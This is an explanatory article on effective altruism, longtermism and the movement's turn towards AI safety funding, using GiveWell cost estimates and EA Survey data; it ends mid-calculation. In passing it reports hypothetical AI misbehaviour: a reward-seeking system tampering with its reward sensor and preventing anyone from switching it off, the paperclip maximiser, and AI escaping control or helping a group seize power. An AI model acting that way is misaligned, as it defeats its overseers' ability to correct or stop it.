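# Effective Altruism, Longtermism and AI Safety Advocacy

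## What do effective altruists and longtermists believe?

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, then give money or choose careers accordingly. The movement developed in Oxford and the United States in the late 2000s and took its name in 2011. Its members have since directed billions of dollars towards malaria prevention, the welfare of farmed animals, protection against pandemics, and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go well is among the most important moral tasks today. It is younger and more contested than effective altruism, and many effective altruists do not accept it, though some do.

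Effective altruists share four commitments. They are impartial, counting a benefit equally whether it goes to a neighbour or a stranger on another continent, and many extend this to animals. They look for the most good their money or time can do. They rely on evidence, preferably from controlled trials, and on explicit reasoning where trials are impossible. They also compare causes before choosing one, asking whether money would do more good spent on literacy, cancer, factory farming or something else, whereas most charities start with a single problem and look for good ways to tackle it.

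Comparing causes is probably the most distinctive of these habits. Ken Berger and Robert Penna of Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities, called it moralistic and elitist. William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher and one of the movement's founders, replied that weighing one group's interests against another's is difficult and sometimes impossible, but often necessary. He considered giving to art galleries more elitist than comparing causes.

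Effective altruists disagree about how much people must give. Some believe that they should do the most good possible with everything they have, others only with a share they set aside for this. MacAskill has come to favour a qualified version, in which people seek to do the most good without violating moral constraints, such as obligations to those near them. That separates effective altruism, at least in theory, from utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is always the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. In *Longtermism*, MacAskill (2019) complained that people still confused the movement with utilitarianism, and also with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

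### The drowning child

Effective altruism's best-known argument predates the movement. In his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", the Australian philosopher Peter Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in to save the child, even though it will spoil their clothes. Singer explains this judgment by the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.

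The principle applies beyond the case of the pond. Children die every day of diseases that a modest donation could prevent, and most people in rich countries could make that donation by giving up something comparable to a set of clothes. Singer concludes that they have the same obligation as the passer-by. A child ten thousand miles away is harder to see, but Singer denies that distance makes the death matter less. The Life You Can Save, a charity named after Singer's 2009 book, still uses the story to recruit donors and presents it as the root of its mission in *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment*.

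The argument depends largely on whether donating really is like rescuing the child from the pond. One obvious difference is that the pond contains one child, whereas the world has a great many poor people, so the same argument applies again after each donation. Taken literally, the principle requires people to keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something as important as a life. Few people live that way, and effective altruists mostly ask for less, such as a tenth of income.

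The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a different objection in 2006. If only the number of lives saved matters, then a man in an expensive suit should perhaps let the child drown, sell the suit, and give the money to a charity that will save several children. Appiah thought this plainly wrong. In a 2015 debate, MacAskill was given a similar case, in which a burning building contains a child and a Picasso, and he said that one should rescue the painting and sell it for charity. Appiah's objection seems to apply more to unrestricted maximising than to Singer's principle, which concerns what people owe when the sacrifice is small. It also helps explain the appeal of the later definition, which includes moral constraints.

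A factual difference remains, because the passer-by can see the child come out of the water, while a donor cannot see whether a charity has saved anyone. Finding out whether a given charity saves people, and at what cost, takes research, and the movement's first institutions developed largely to do that research and act on it.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that accomplish the most per dollar. GiveWell has since directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention alone. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher also at Oxford, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working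 life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Later that year the two Oxford groups set up an umbrella organisation and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name. By then its members were already mixing with a separate group of people who worried about AI and human extinction.

### What a life costs

GiveWell's recommendations show the method at its most concrete. As of September 2025, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* had four entries, with these average estimates for the grants of 2022 to 2024:

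| Charity | Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved | GiveWell's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements for children under five | about $2 per child per year | $3,500 | very strong |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive medicine in the malaria season | about $7 per child | $4,000 | exceptionally strong |
| New Incentives | Cash for carers who bring infants for vaccination in northern Nigeria | about $146 per infant | $4,500 | exceptionally strong |
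| Against Malaria Foundation | Bednets | about $6 per net | $5,500 | exceptionally strong |

A donor with $38,500 to give can expect to save 11 lives through Helen Keller Intl (at $3,500 per life) or 7 through the Against Malaria Foundation (at $5,500 per life). Both are excellent uses of the money by ordinary standards. But on these figures, a donor who chooses the Against Malaria Foundation saves four fewer lives than the same money could have saved, and an effective altruist counts those four lives against the choice.

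Newcomers are often surprised that saving a life costs so much more than a bed net, and GiveWell (2021) addresses this. The main reason is that most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one, so a charity must hand out about 900 nets to prevent one death, at $6 a net and $5,500 a life.

GiveWell (2017) lists many limitations of its estimates and also gives significant weight to other factors, including an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence. In the example above, vitamin A supplements cost less per life saved than nets, but the studies of nets have more consistent results. If the supplements saved 36% fewer lives than GiveWell estimates, the two charities would be equally cost-effective. A sensible donor would therefore give little weight to the ranking within the table. Effective altruists care more about the difference between all four of these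 programmes and the many charities whose effects nobody has measured.

GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised $616 million in its 2025 accounting year and directed $427 million to work in 32 countries. It estimates that the $427 million will save 86,000 lives, or about one life per $5,000, ignoring anything else the money achieved.

### Uncertain bets and neglected problems

Bednets are comparatively easy to evaluate because researchers have tested them many times. Other ways of doing good may fail completely or succeed on an enormous scale. To compare these with safer options, effective altruists calculate expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results.

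Suppose one grant is certain to save 10 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the safe grant is 10 lives, and the expected value of the gamble is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 20 lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone will choose the gamble, knowing it will fail 99 times out of 100. This seems sensible for a funder who makes a great many independent bets of this kind, because the results should average out, but less so when there is only one bet or when the 1% is a guess.

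Effective altruists differ over how far to follow expected-value calculations. The best evidence of their opinions is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities conducts among people involved in the movement, most recently in 2024. Respondents tended to say they were comfortable supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact, but on average they were neutral about the statement that one should be roughly indifferent to risk even if this raises the odds of having no impact.

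Nobody can calculate an expected value for every possible project in the world, so effective altruists first narrow the field to promising cause areas, the broad problems to which they direct money and careers. For this they use three tests. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem receives at present, and tractability is how much difference extra effort would make. One can write the tests as a product, in which the intermediate quantities cancel:

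good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The three factors correspond to scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A hypothetical example shows why neglectedness can matter so much. Suppose one disease kills a million people a year and receives $10 billion of spending, while another kills 100,000 and receives $10 million. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending on either disease would prevent 0.1% of its deaths. An extra $100 million would then save 1,000 people from the first disease, at $100,000 per life, while an extra $100,000 would save 100 people from the second, at $1,000 per life. Extra spending on the second disease would save a hundred times as many lives per dollar, even though that disease kills a tenth as many people.

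The weak point is the assumption that problems are equally tractable. A problem may attract little money because experienced funders looked at it and found nothing useful to do, and some efforts achieve nothing until they reach a certain size. The tests are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding what to fund. But they consistently favour large, unfashionable causes, which partly explains why people who began with malaria became interested in engineered pandemics and AI.

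### Longtermism

If distance in space does not reduce a person's moral importance, distance in time may not either. People who took this view used to describe themselves, awkwardly, as interested in reducing existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Global catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers worldwide harm whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation later recovered.

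MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, partly because people can be concerned about existential risk without being concerned about the long run, and vice versa. Somebody who thinks extinction is likely this century has good reason to work against it for the sake of people alive now, even if they don't consider the distant future. People concerned about the long run may prefer to improve political institutions or moral values before they become hard to change, or, like the economist Tyler Cowen, to speed up economic growth.

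Longtermism was originally defined as the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects in the very long run. Two years later MacAskill decided that this claim was too strong for the word "longtermism" on its own. Environmentalists believe that protecting the environment is important, but not that it is always the most important thing, and MacAskill guessed that most people would find a similarly modest claim about the future attractive. In 2021 he settled on the definition still in use, that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) use almost the same words in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of the idea.

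Longtermism treats the long-term future as *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermism makes the much more demanding claim that it is *the* key moral priority. A longtermist can divide money between bednets and the far future in good conscience, but a strong longtermist needs a special reason to spend on anything whose main benefits fall in this century.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill made the most careful attempt to state the strong view exactly. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) distinguishes a claim about value (axiological) from a claim about what people ought to do (deontic). The axiological claim is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future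 here begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. One could therefore shortlist options by looking only at effects more than a century away, then use the nearer effects to choose among them.

Greaves and MacAskill use "the most important decisions" to mean how a society spends its resources, how an individual donates, and which career a person chooses. Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, according to the GiveWell figure they use. A $100 donation therefore saves 0.025 lives, and strong longtermism requires that some other use of the $100 have a far larger expected benefit in the distant future. They are explicit that this claim is comparative and does not imply that bednets do little good.

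The case for longtermism rests on three premises, which MacAskill sets out in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*: future people count, there may be very many of them, and we can affect how their lives go. Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, calls these premises boringly obvious at first sight.

The claim that future people count means, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. This is stronger than saying that future people matter somewhat. Economists commonly discount future welfare simply because it lies in the future, and MacAskill gives 1.5% a year as a typical rate. At that rate, a life a thousand years from now is worth about one three-millionth of a life today. MacAskill wants the definition of longtermism to exclude such discounting, but he allows people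 to favour their own children over strangers, or to spend $10 at the cinema even if it would do more good spent on bednets.

The claim about the number of future people is a forecast, and the argument needs only a fairly cautious version of it. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. If people remain on Earth for a million years, at ten billion lives a century, 100 trillion people will live in that time, or more than 12,000 for every person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill also consider futures with space settlements or conscious machines, where the totals are vastly larger.

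The premise most open to doubt is that we can affect future people's lives. The effects of most actions fade or spread in ways that nobody can foresee, so longtermists look for the rare events whose consequences would last, above all human extinction. The three premises also don't establish the strong view on their own. MacAskill reaches it by adding that people should judge acts impartially by their consequences and go by expected value, and many moral philosophers reject one or both of these claims.

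### Who belongs

Many effective altruists are not longtermists. In a 2022 essay for the *New York Times*, MacAskill recalled taking a long time to come round to the idea. The 2024 EA Survey included a statement close to strong longtermism, that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but one cluster of respondents agreed and another did not.

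The same division appears when respondents say where the movement's resources should go. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports average shares of 36.6% for causes that help people in the near term, 35.0% for longtermist causes, 24.3% for animals and 10.0% for everything else. (These add up to about 106%, so they are best read as rough proportions.) People who describe themselves as highly engaged would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people in the near term, while the less engaged would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to people in the near term. A critic who mainly meets the movement's professionals will therefore think its wider following is more longtermist than it is.

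About 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Animal welfare is now close behind. A quarter of respondents are vegan and another fifth are vegetarian, which suggests that many of them act on their concern for animals.

The movement's demographics are also familiar to outsiders because they make it easy to caricature. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported the main figures in *Fortune*: 70% of respondents lean left, 68.8% are men, 75% are white, and the average age is 32.4. Only 4.5% lean right, fewer than the 7.3% who call themselves libertarian. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's 25 highest-ranked. Only a minority fit the popular image of the effective altruist as a banker who gives away a salary. About 15%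 named earning to give as their main career strategy, up from about 10% in 2022, while 18.5% named research.

These percentages describe the 2,078 people who chose to answer, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* acknowledges that there is no complete count of effective altruists to check the sample against, so its representativeness can't be measured exactly. The organisers suspect that it under-represents less engaged people, which would mean that effective altruists as a whole are somewhat less longtermist than the survey suggests.

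Effective altruism has no membership roll, so there is no count of effective altruists. Giving What We Can keeps a list of people who have taken its pledge, but people can take the pledge without caring for the movement, and many committed effective altruists have never taken it. The movement also has no leader, though Singer, MacAskill and Ord have influence through their books, and large donors have more direct influence. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises conferences and can turn people away from them, but it cannot decide who is an effective altruist or speak for all of them. The people who call themselves effective altruists are not always the same people whom others call effective altruists.

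## How did a movement about charity come to focus on AI?

When MacAskill and Ord started Giving What We Can in 2009, another group had already spent most of a decade worrying about what would happen if somebody built a machine far more intelligent than people. This group had its own institutes, donors and blogs. AI became a cause for effective altruists largely because this group and the charity reformers met early, liked the same kind of argument, and soon had many members in common.

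### Machine intelligence before effective altruism

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was 20. (The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow.) The institute originally aimed to speed up AI development. Yudkowsky then came to fear that a machine more intelligent than people would endanger them, and from 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, its staff concentrated on that danger. AI scientists mostly ignored the subject. The institute held a yearly conference from 2006, at first with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel, but it remained small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013,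 and for the past few years it has mainly tried to persuade governments and the public to halt work on machines more intelligent than people.

Oxford had a more academic version of the same concern. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 to study threats to humanity as a whole, including AI. In 2003 he had made an early version of the longtermist argument, concluding that utilitarians should care more about even a slight reduction in existential risk than about faster technological progress.

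The two institutes shared an audience online. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a blog that began in 2006 with the Oxford institute's support. In 2009, Yudkowsky's essays became the foundation of a new site, LessWrong. Most of the essays were about how to reason well, with AI as a recurring example. The rationalist community, the network of people that grew up around LessWrong, learned from the essays to put probabilities on beliefs, to calculate expected value, and to distrust the feeling that a large number of deaths is only slightly worse than a small one. People with these habits were easily persuaded that charities should publish their cost per life saved.

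### How the two circles met

The people focused on charity and those focused on AI met through work in Oxford. Ord worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute while he was building up Giving What We Can, and the institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In the United States, GiveWell's readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's staff interviewed people from the institute in February 2011, and the same year they spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Holden Karnofsky was unconvinced, and in 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong arguing against donating to the institute. He objected, among other things, that people might well build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions before they built an agent that pursues goals, which would change the problem considerably. But he kept talking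 to the institute's staff, and in 2013 he met them with two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

The first Effective Altruism Summit took place in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, with Tallinn as a keynote speaker. So AI risk was on the programme from the movement's first large gathering, contrary to the common story that the movement abandoned the poor for science fiction some years later. More effective altruists came to take the subject seriously over time.

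Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to turn the movement's attention to AI. Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, and could become a very powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. In his best-known example, the owners of a factory tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The AI understands that nobody wanted this, but it pursues the goal its makers gave it and uses people and everything they depend on as raw material.

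In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference on AI risk, and many prominent researchers signed its open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. That August, Effective Altruism Global, the successor to the 2013 summit, was held on Google's campus in Mountain View. One of the main events was a panel on AI with Musk and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Dylan Matthews, who covered the conference for *Vox* and was sympathetic to the movement, left worried that existential risk was crowding out extreme poverty as a cause.

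### Why AI did well on the three tests

Effective altruists heard about AI through shared offices and famous speakers, but that does not explain why a funder that had begun by comparing malaria charities made it a priority. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now Coefficient Giving, published its reasons. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) came from what its staff called a shallow investigation. The next year, in a post with almost the same title, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would take more senior staff time than any other cause. He discussed the cause's scale (which he called importance), neglectedness and tractability.

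Karnofsky's argument about scale began with what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought the chance of it within 20 years was at least 10%. He expected the results to be good on the whole, but thought they could be catastrophic if terrorists or authoritarian governments misused the technology, or if a system pursued a badly specified goal. He considered a global catastrophe of the second kind fairly unlikely, since people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes.

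Neglectedness was by far the easiest test to apply. Open Philanthropy found only a handful of small organisations working on the problem. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. Musk's gift was several times as large as the two combined. When the Future of Life Institute asked for research proposals, it received about 300, requesting nearly $100 million in all. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more of them.

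Karnofsky's main reservation had long been tractability: transformative AI might be more than a century away, and work on a technology that nobody had invented could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he now thought it might arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods of 2016 might still be relevant, and partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could already study. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most reward. A system that plays Atari games gets reward by raising its score. A more capable system, acting outside the game, might discover that it could get more reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and by preventing anyone from switching the system off. He also thought that donors could do good by helping a field grow, even if its early research produced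 nothing useful.

A rough calculation shows how the tests combine. Suppose a donor in 2015 accepted the 10% chance of transformative AI and guessed that, if it came, it had a 1% chance of killing all 7.3 billion people then alive. (The 1% is invented for this example.) The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.01 × 7.3 billion, or 7.3 million. Giving $1 million a year for 20 years to buy bednets, at $5,500 per life saved, would save about 3,600 people. To do as well, the same money spent on AI safety would have to remove about 0.05% of the risk (3,600 / 7.3 million). MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together were spending a little over $2 million a year, so the donor only had to believe that expanding this tiny field by nearly half would reduce the risk by that much.

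That seems a modest thing to believe, which is why so many effective altruists found the argument compelling. But it's nearly impossible to check, unlike the effect of bednets. Nobody in 2015 could say whether more AI safety research would reduce the risk by one part in two thousand, by a tenth or not at all, or even make matters worse. Karnofsky conceded that harm was a real possibility. He believed efforts to publicise the risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which might lead to bad regulation.

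Open Philanthropy's staff had looked hard for good arguments against preparing for the risk and had interviewed senior computer scientists. They found the published objections largely unconvincing, mainly because many critics attacked the idea of angry, conscious machines, which Bostrom and Russell had not proposed. Their argument about the 2015 open letter was less rigorous and should not have persuaded anyone very much, because it treated either explanation for the signatures as a reason for concern. They argued that there was reason to worry if the signatories really feared losing control of AI, and also if they had signed without thinking about it, since that meant the people best placed to examine the problem were not doing so.

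Open Philanthropy then had strikingly little interest in politics, given what came later. Its 2015 report called advocating for regulation premature because people understood the risks and the policy options so poorly. Open Philanthropy even guessed that technical research would make regulation seem less necessary, since the public would see that computer scientists were working on the problem.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

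The field has grown since then. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other work. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count leaves out some Chinese groups and many academics and company researchers who do similar work under other names.

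If each of those 1,100 people costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, the field spends $220 million a year on staff alone. An extra $1 million now enlarges the field by less than 0.5%, when it once would have enlarged it by nearly half. For the donor in the example, AI safety has become about a hundred times less neglected, and if nothing else has changed, the case for giving to it is weaker by the same factor.

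But the donor's view of the risk has probably changed as well. A donor who now sees a 50% chance of transformative AI, and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, expects about 205 million deaths, or 28 times as many as before. That offsets most of the field's growth, but still leaves a donation about a quarter as attractive as it was in 2015. Lower estimates make the cause look crowded, while higher ones make it look more urgent than ever. Few effective altruists would still call AI safety as neglected as it was in 2015, when two institutes with a couple of million dollars between them did most of the work. Many would call it neglected compared with the size of the problem, or with what companies spend on making AI more capable. The comparison with company spending is much easier to defend.

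### What the movement's members thought

The EA Survey has included questions about causes since 2014 and has used a five-point scale for them since 2015. Respondents rate each cause separately, so they can rate more than one as a top priority.

| Survey | Global poverty and health | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | clearly first | about 16% would give it no resources |
| 2017 | 41% called it the top priority | 16% called it the top priority; about 6% would give it no resources |
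| 2019 | most top-priority ratings | third, just behind climate change |
| 2022 | among the two highest-rated causes | among the two highest-rated causes, and first among highly engaged people |
| 2024 | 30% called it the top priority | 35% called it the top priority |

In 2017, 62.7% of survey respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% of respondents elsewhere (McCormick 2017). Many of the movement's organisations were in the Bay Area, so their staff lived among the people most likely to prioritise AI.

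A rising average can mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) distinguished between these explanations by comparing the answers of 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority, while only 7 moved it out of that group. Nine raised poverty into the group and 17 moved it out. So at least some effective altruists changed their minds about AI, though people who fill in the same survey twice are probably more committed than most.

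Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty. When respondents had to choose one broad area, the most popular choice was the long-term future, which includes AI, at 41%. People more involved in the movement favoured it more strongly, and this was still true in 2024.

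Involvement may persuade people to favor AI more, but people who dislike a movement's priorities also tend to leave it. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for a decline in their interest over the past year. Such departures would make the remaining members keener on AI even if nobody had changed their mind, and the surveys cannot show how much of the trend is due to these departures.

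Peter Singer was among those who objected, and by 2019 he was warning that the movement's focus could become too narrow and that it would struggle to attract broad support with existential risk as its public face. Later surveys partly support him. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, report that among highly engaged people in 2022, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to causes that help people in the near term. Among less engaged people, the figures were 26% and 31%. In a smaller survey a year later, they asked whether people would still have joined if the movement had not been working on the causes that interested them at the time. 57% thought they probably would have, but nearly a third thought they probably would not. For this group, the choice of causes matters at least as much as the movement's general principles.

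Support for AI as a cause has also started to grow without a matching rise in support for longtermism. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that AI and animal welfare were the only causes to have gained support since 2022, while agreement with the statement close to strong longtermism fell very slightly, by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Respondents who agree with the statement still tend to rate AI higher than other respondents do.

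### What is the movement for now?

The Future of Humanity Institute, where much of this began, closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. By the time it closed, work on AI safety had spread to companies, governments and dozens of other organisations. The field no longer needed to be based in a philosophy department, and it was becoming less clear whether it needed effective altruism.

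MacAskill left his Oxford post in 2024 and now works at Forethought, a research organisation, on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. His *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders, described effective altruism as being displaced by AI safety, the field it had helped to create. On university campuses, AI safety groups were replacing effective altruism groups. Many people in AI safety regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement and did not mind if it faded away, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare.

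MacAskill rejected both views. He wanted effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that people who work on AI safety mostly leave alone. Examples are whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection, what character companies should give those systems, how a small group might use AI to seize power, and who should govern outer space. He thought such topics should make up at least 30% of what the movement teaches. He wanted about 15% of its members to work mainly on nontraditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. Work on global health, animals, pandemics and AI safety would continue.

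This repeats the reasoning of 2015, except that AI safety is now the crowded field. According to MacAskill, a technical safety researcher at some companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, and fellowships train a steady supply of candidates. Hardly anyone is training to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He compared the newer problems to AI risk in about 2014, when there were many unanswered questions and almost no jobs. He therefore expected most people to start in other careers and switch later.

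His second reason was that the movement seemed to him intellectually adrift. Its online forum had become dull, and many of its best thinkers had stopped taking part. One reader replied that effective altruists don't need exciting new ideas to do a great deal of good, and gave bednets as an obvious example.

MacAskill admitted that his argument would look weak to anyone who thinks AI is very likely to escape human control, since for them little else matters until somebody solves that problem. The argument would also matter less if AGI were far off. He thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years, and he described his focus on AI as a plan for the next five years, after which he would reassess.

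## Does concern about AI depend on longtermism?

Effective altruists have become more supportive of AI as a cause without becoming more supportive of longtermism. These views are consistent, because people alive now have reason enough to fear an AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. Longtermism matters more to the narrower question of how many resources should go to AI safety at the expense of other good causes and people alive now.

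### Counting everyone who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made a longtermist argument that utilitarians should put safety before faster technological progress. He supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the lives possible in that time, whereas extinction would lose all of them. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, raising the probability that humanity reaches them by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time.

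In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. AI accounted for most of this, at 10%, which he reached by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it would then end in catastrophe. He gave engineered pandemics 3%, nuclear war and climate change 0.1% each, and all natural hazards together 0.01%. These are one well-informed person's judgments, and nobody can check them against past frequencies. But anyone who accepts them will naturally worry far more about AI than about asteroids. Ord also had reasons for wanting to prevent extinction that don't depend on the number of future people. He thought, for example, that extinction would betray earlier generations, who handed down a project they expected others to continue.

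Greaves and MacAskill make the argument by comparing donations to AI safety and bednets. They assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore reduce the risk by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. A $100 donation, a ten-millionth of that sum, would reduce it by one in a trillion. If 100 trillion people are still to come, that donation does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives if the $100 is spent on bednets.

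The figure of 100 trillion is their lowest, and assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no machine is ever conscious. They repeat the exercise for larger futures and for two other dangers:

| What $100 buys | Lives, if 10¹⁴ people are to come | Lives, if 10¹⁸ | Lives, if 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
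| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Greaves and MacAskill prefer the right-hand column. A reader who finds space settlement too speculative has to use the left-hand one, where reducing AI risk is the only one of the three options that saves more lives than bednets for the same money. That is awkward, because the AI estimate has the weakest evidence of the three and the asteroid estimate the strongest. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. They regard a 0.1% risk as very cautious, since the AI researchers in one survey gave a median of 5%. But if the risk and the share averted were both 0.001%, the $100 would save only 0.001 lives, far fewer than bednets would. They think nobody could reasonably believe both numbers, though they accept that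 this is contentious.

### Counting only people alive now

If we ignore future generations, the same donation's one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets would. If the risk is 10%, as Ord believes, and $1 billion would still avert 1% of it, the donation saves 0.8 lives, 32 times as many as bednets. For a donor who cares only about people alive today, the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is and how easily money can prevent it.

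Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in the movement, thought the danger from AI was close enough that concern about it did not require longtermism. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that forecast, AI might kill "you and everyone you know", and Alexander saw little sense in introducing the subject by asking people to care about the year 30,000. He preferred objections to focus on whether the danger was real.

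Alexander did look for a case in which the two outlooks would disagree. In his example, one project would certainly lift a billion people out of poverty, while another would have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each project does as much good for the living as saving 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living might be indifferent, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war. But the example needed an implausibly good poverty programme, and Alexander doubted that such choices often arise. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million, and he thought that $30 million could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

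He may have been right, but this is a guess about tractability. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, $30 million buys only about a third of a one-in-a-million reduction in risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the same year, gives one estimate of $104,167 per present life saved for pandemic work, although the writer thought the true cost might be far lower. A reader of the post guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective and that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good.

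Governments face a much easier test than donors do, because they already pay far more than $5,500 to save a life. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them will pay $10 million between them, and one of them can expect to be saved. Apply this figure to a project that reduces the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, counting only the United States:

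340 million people × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

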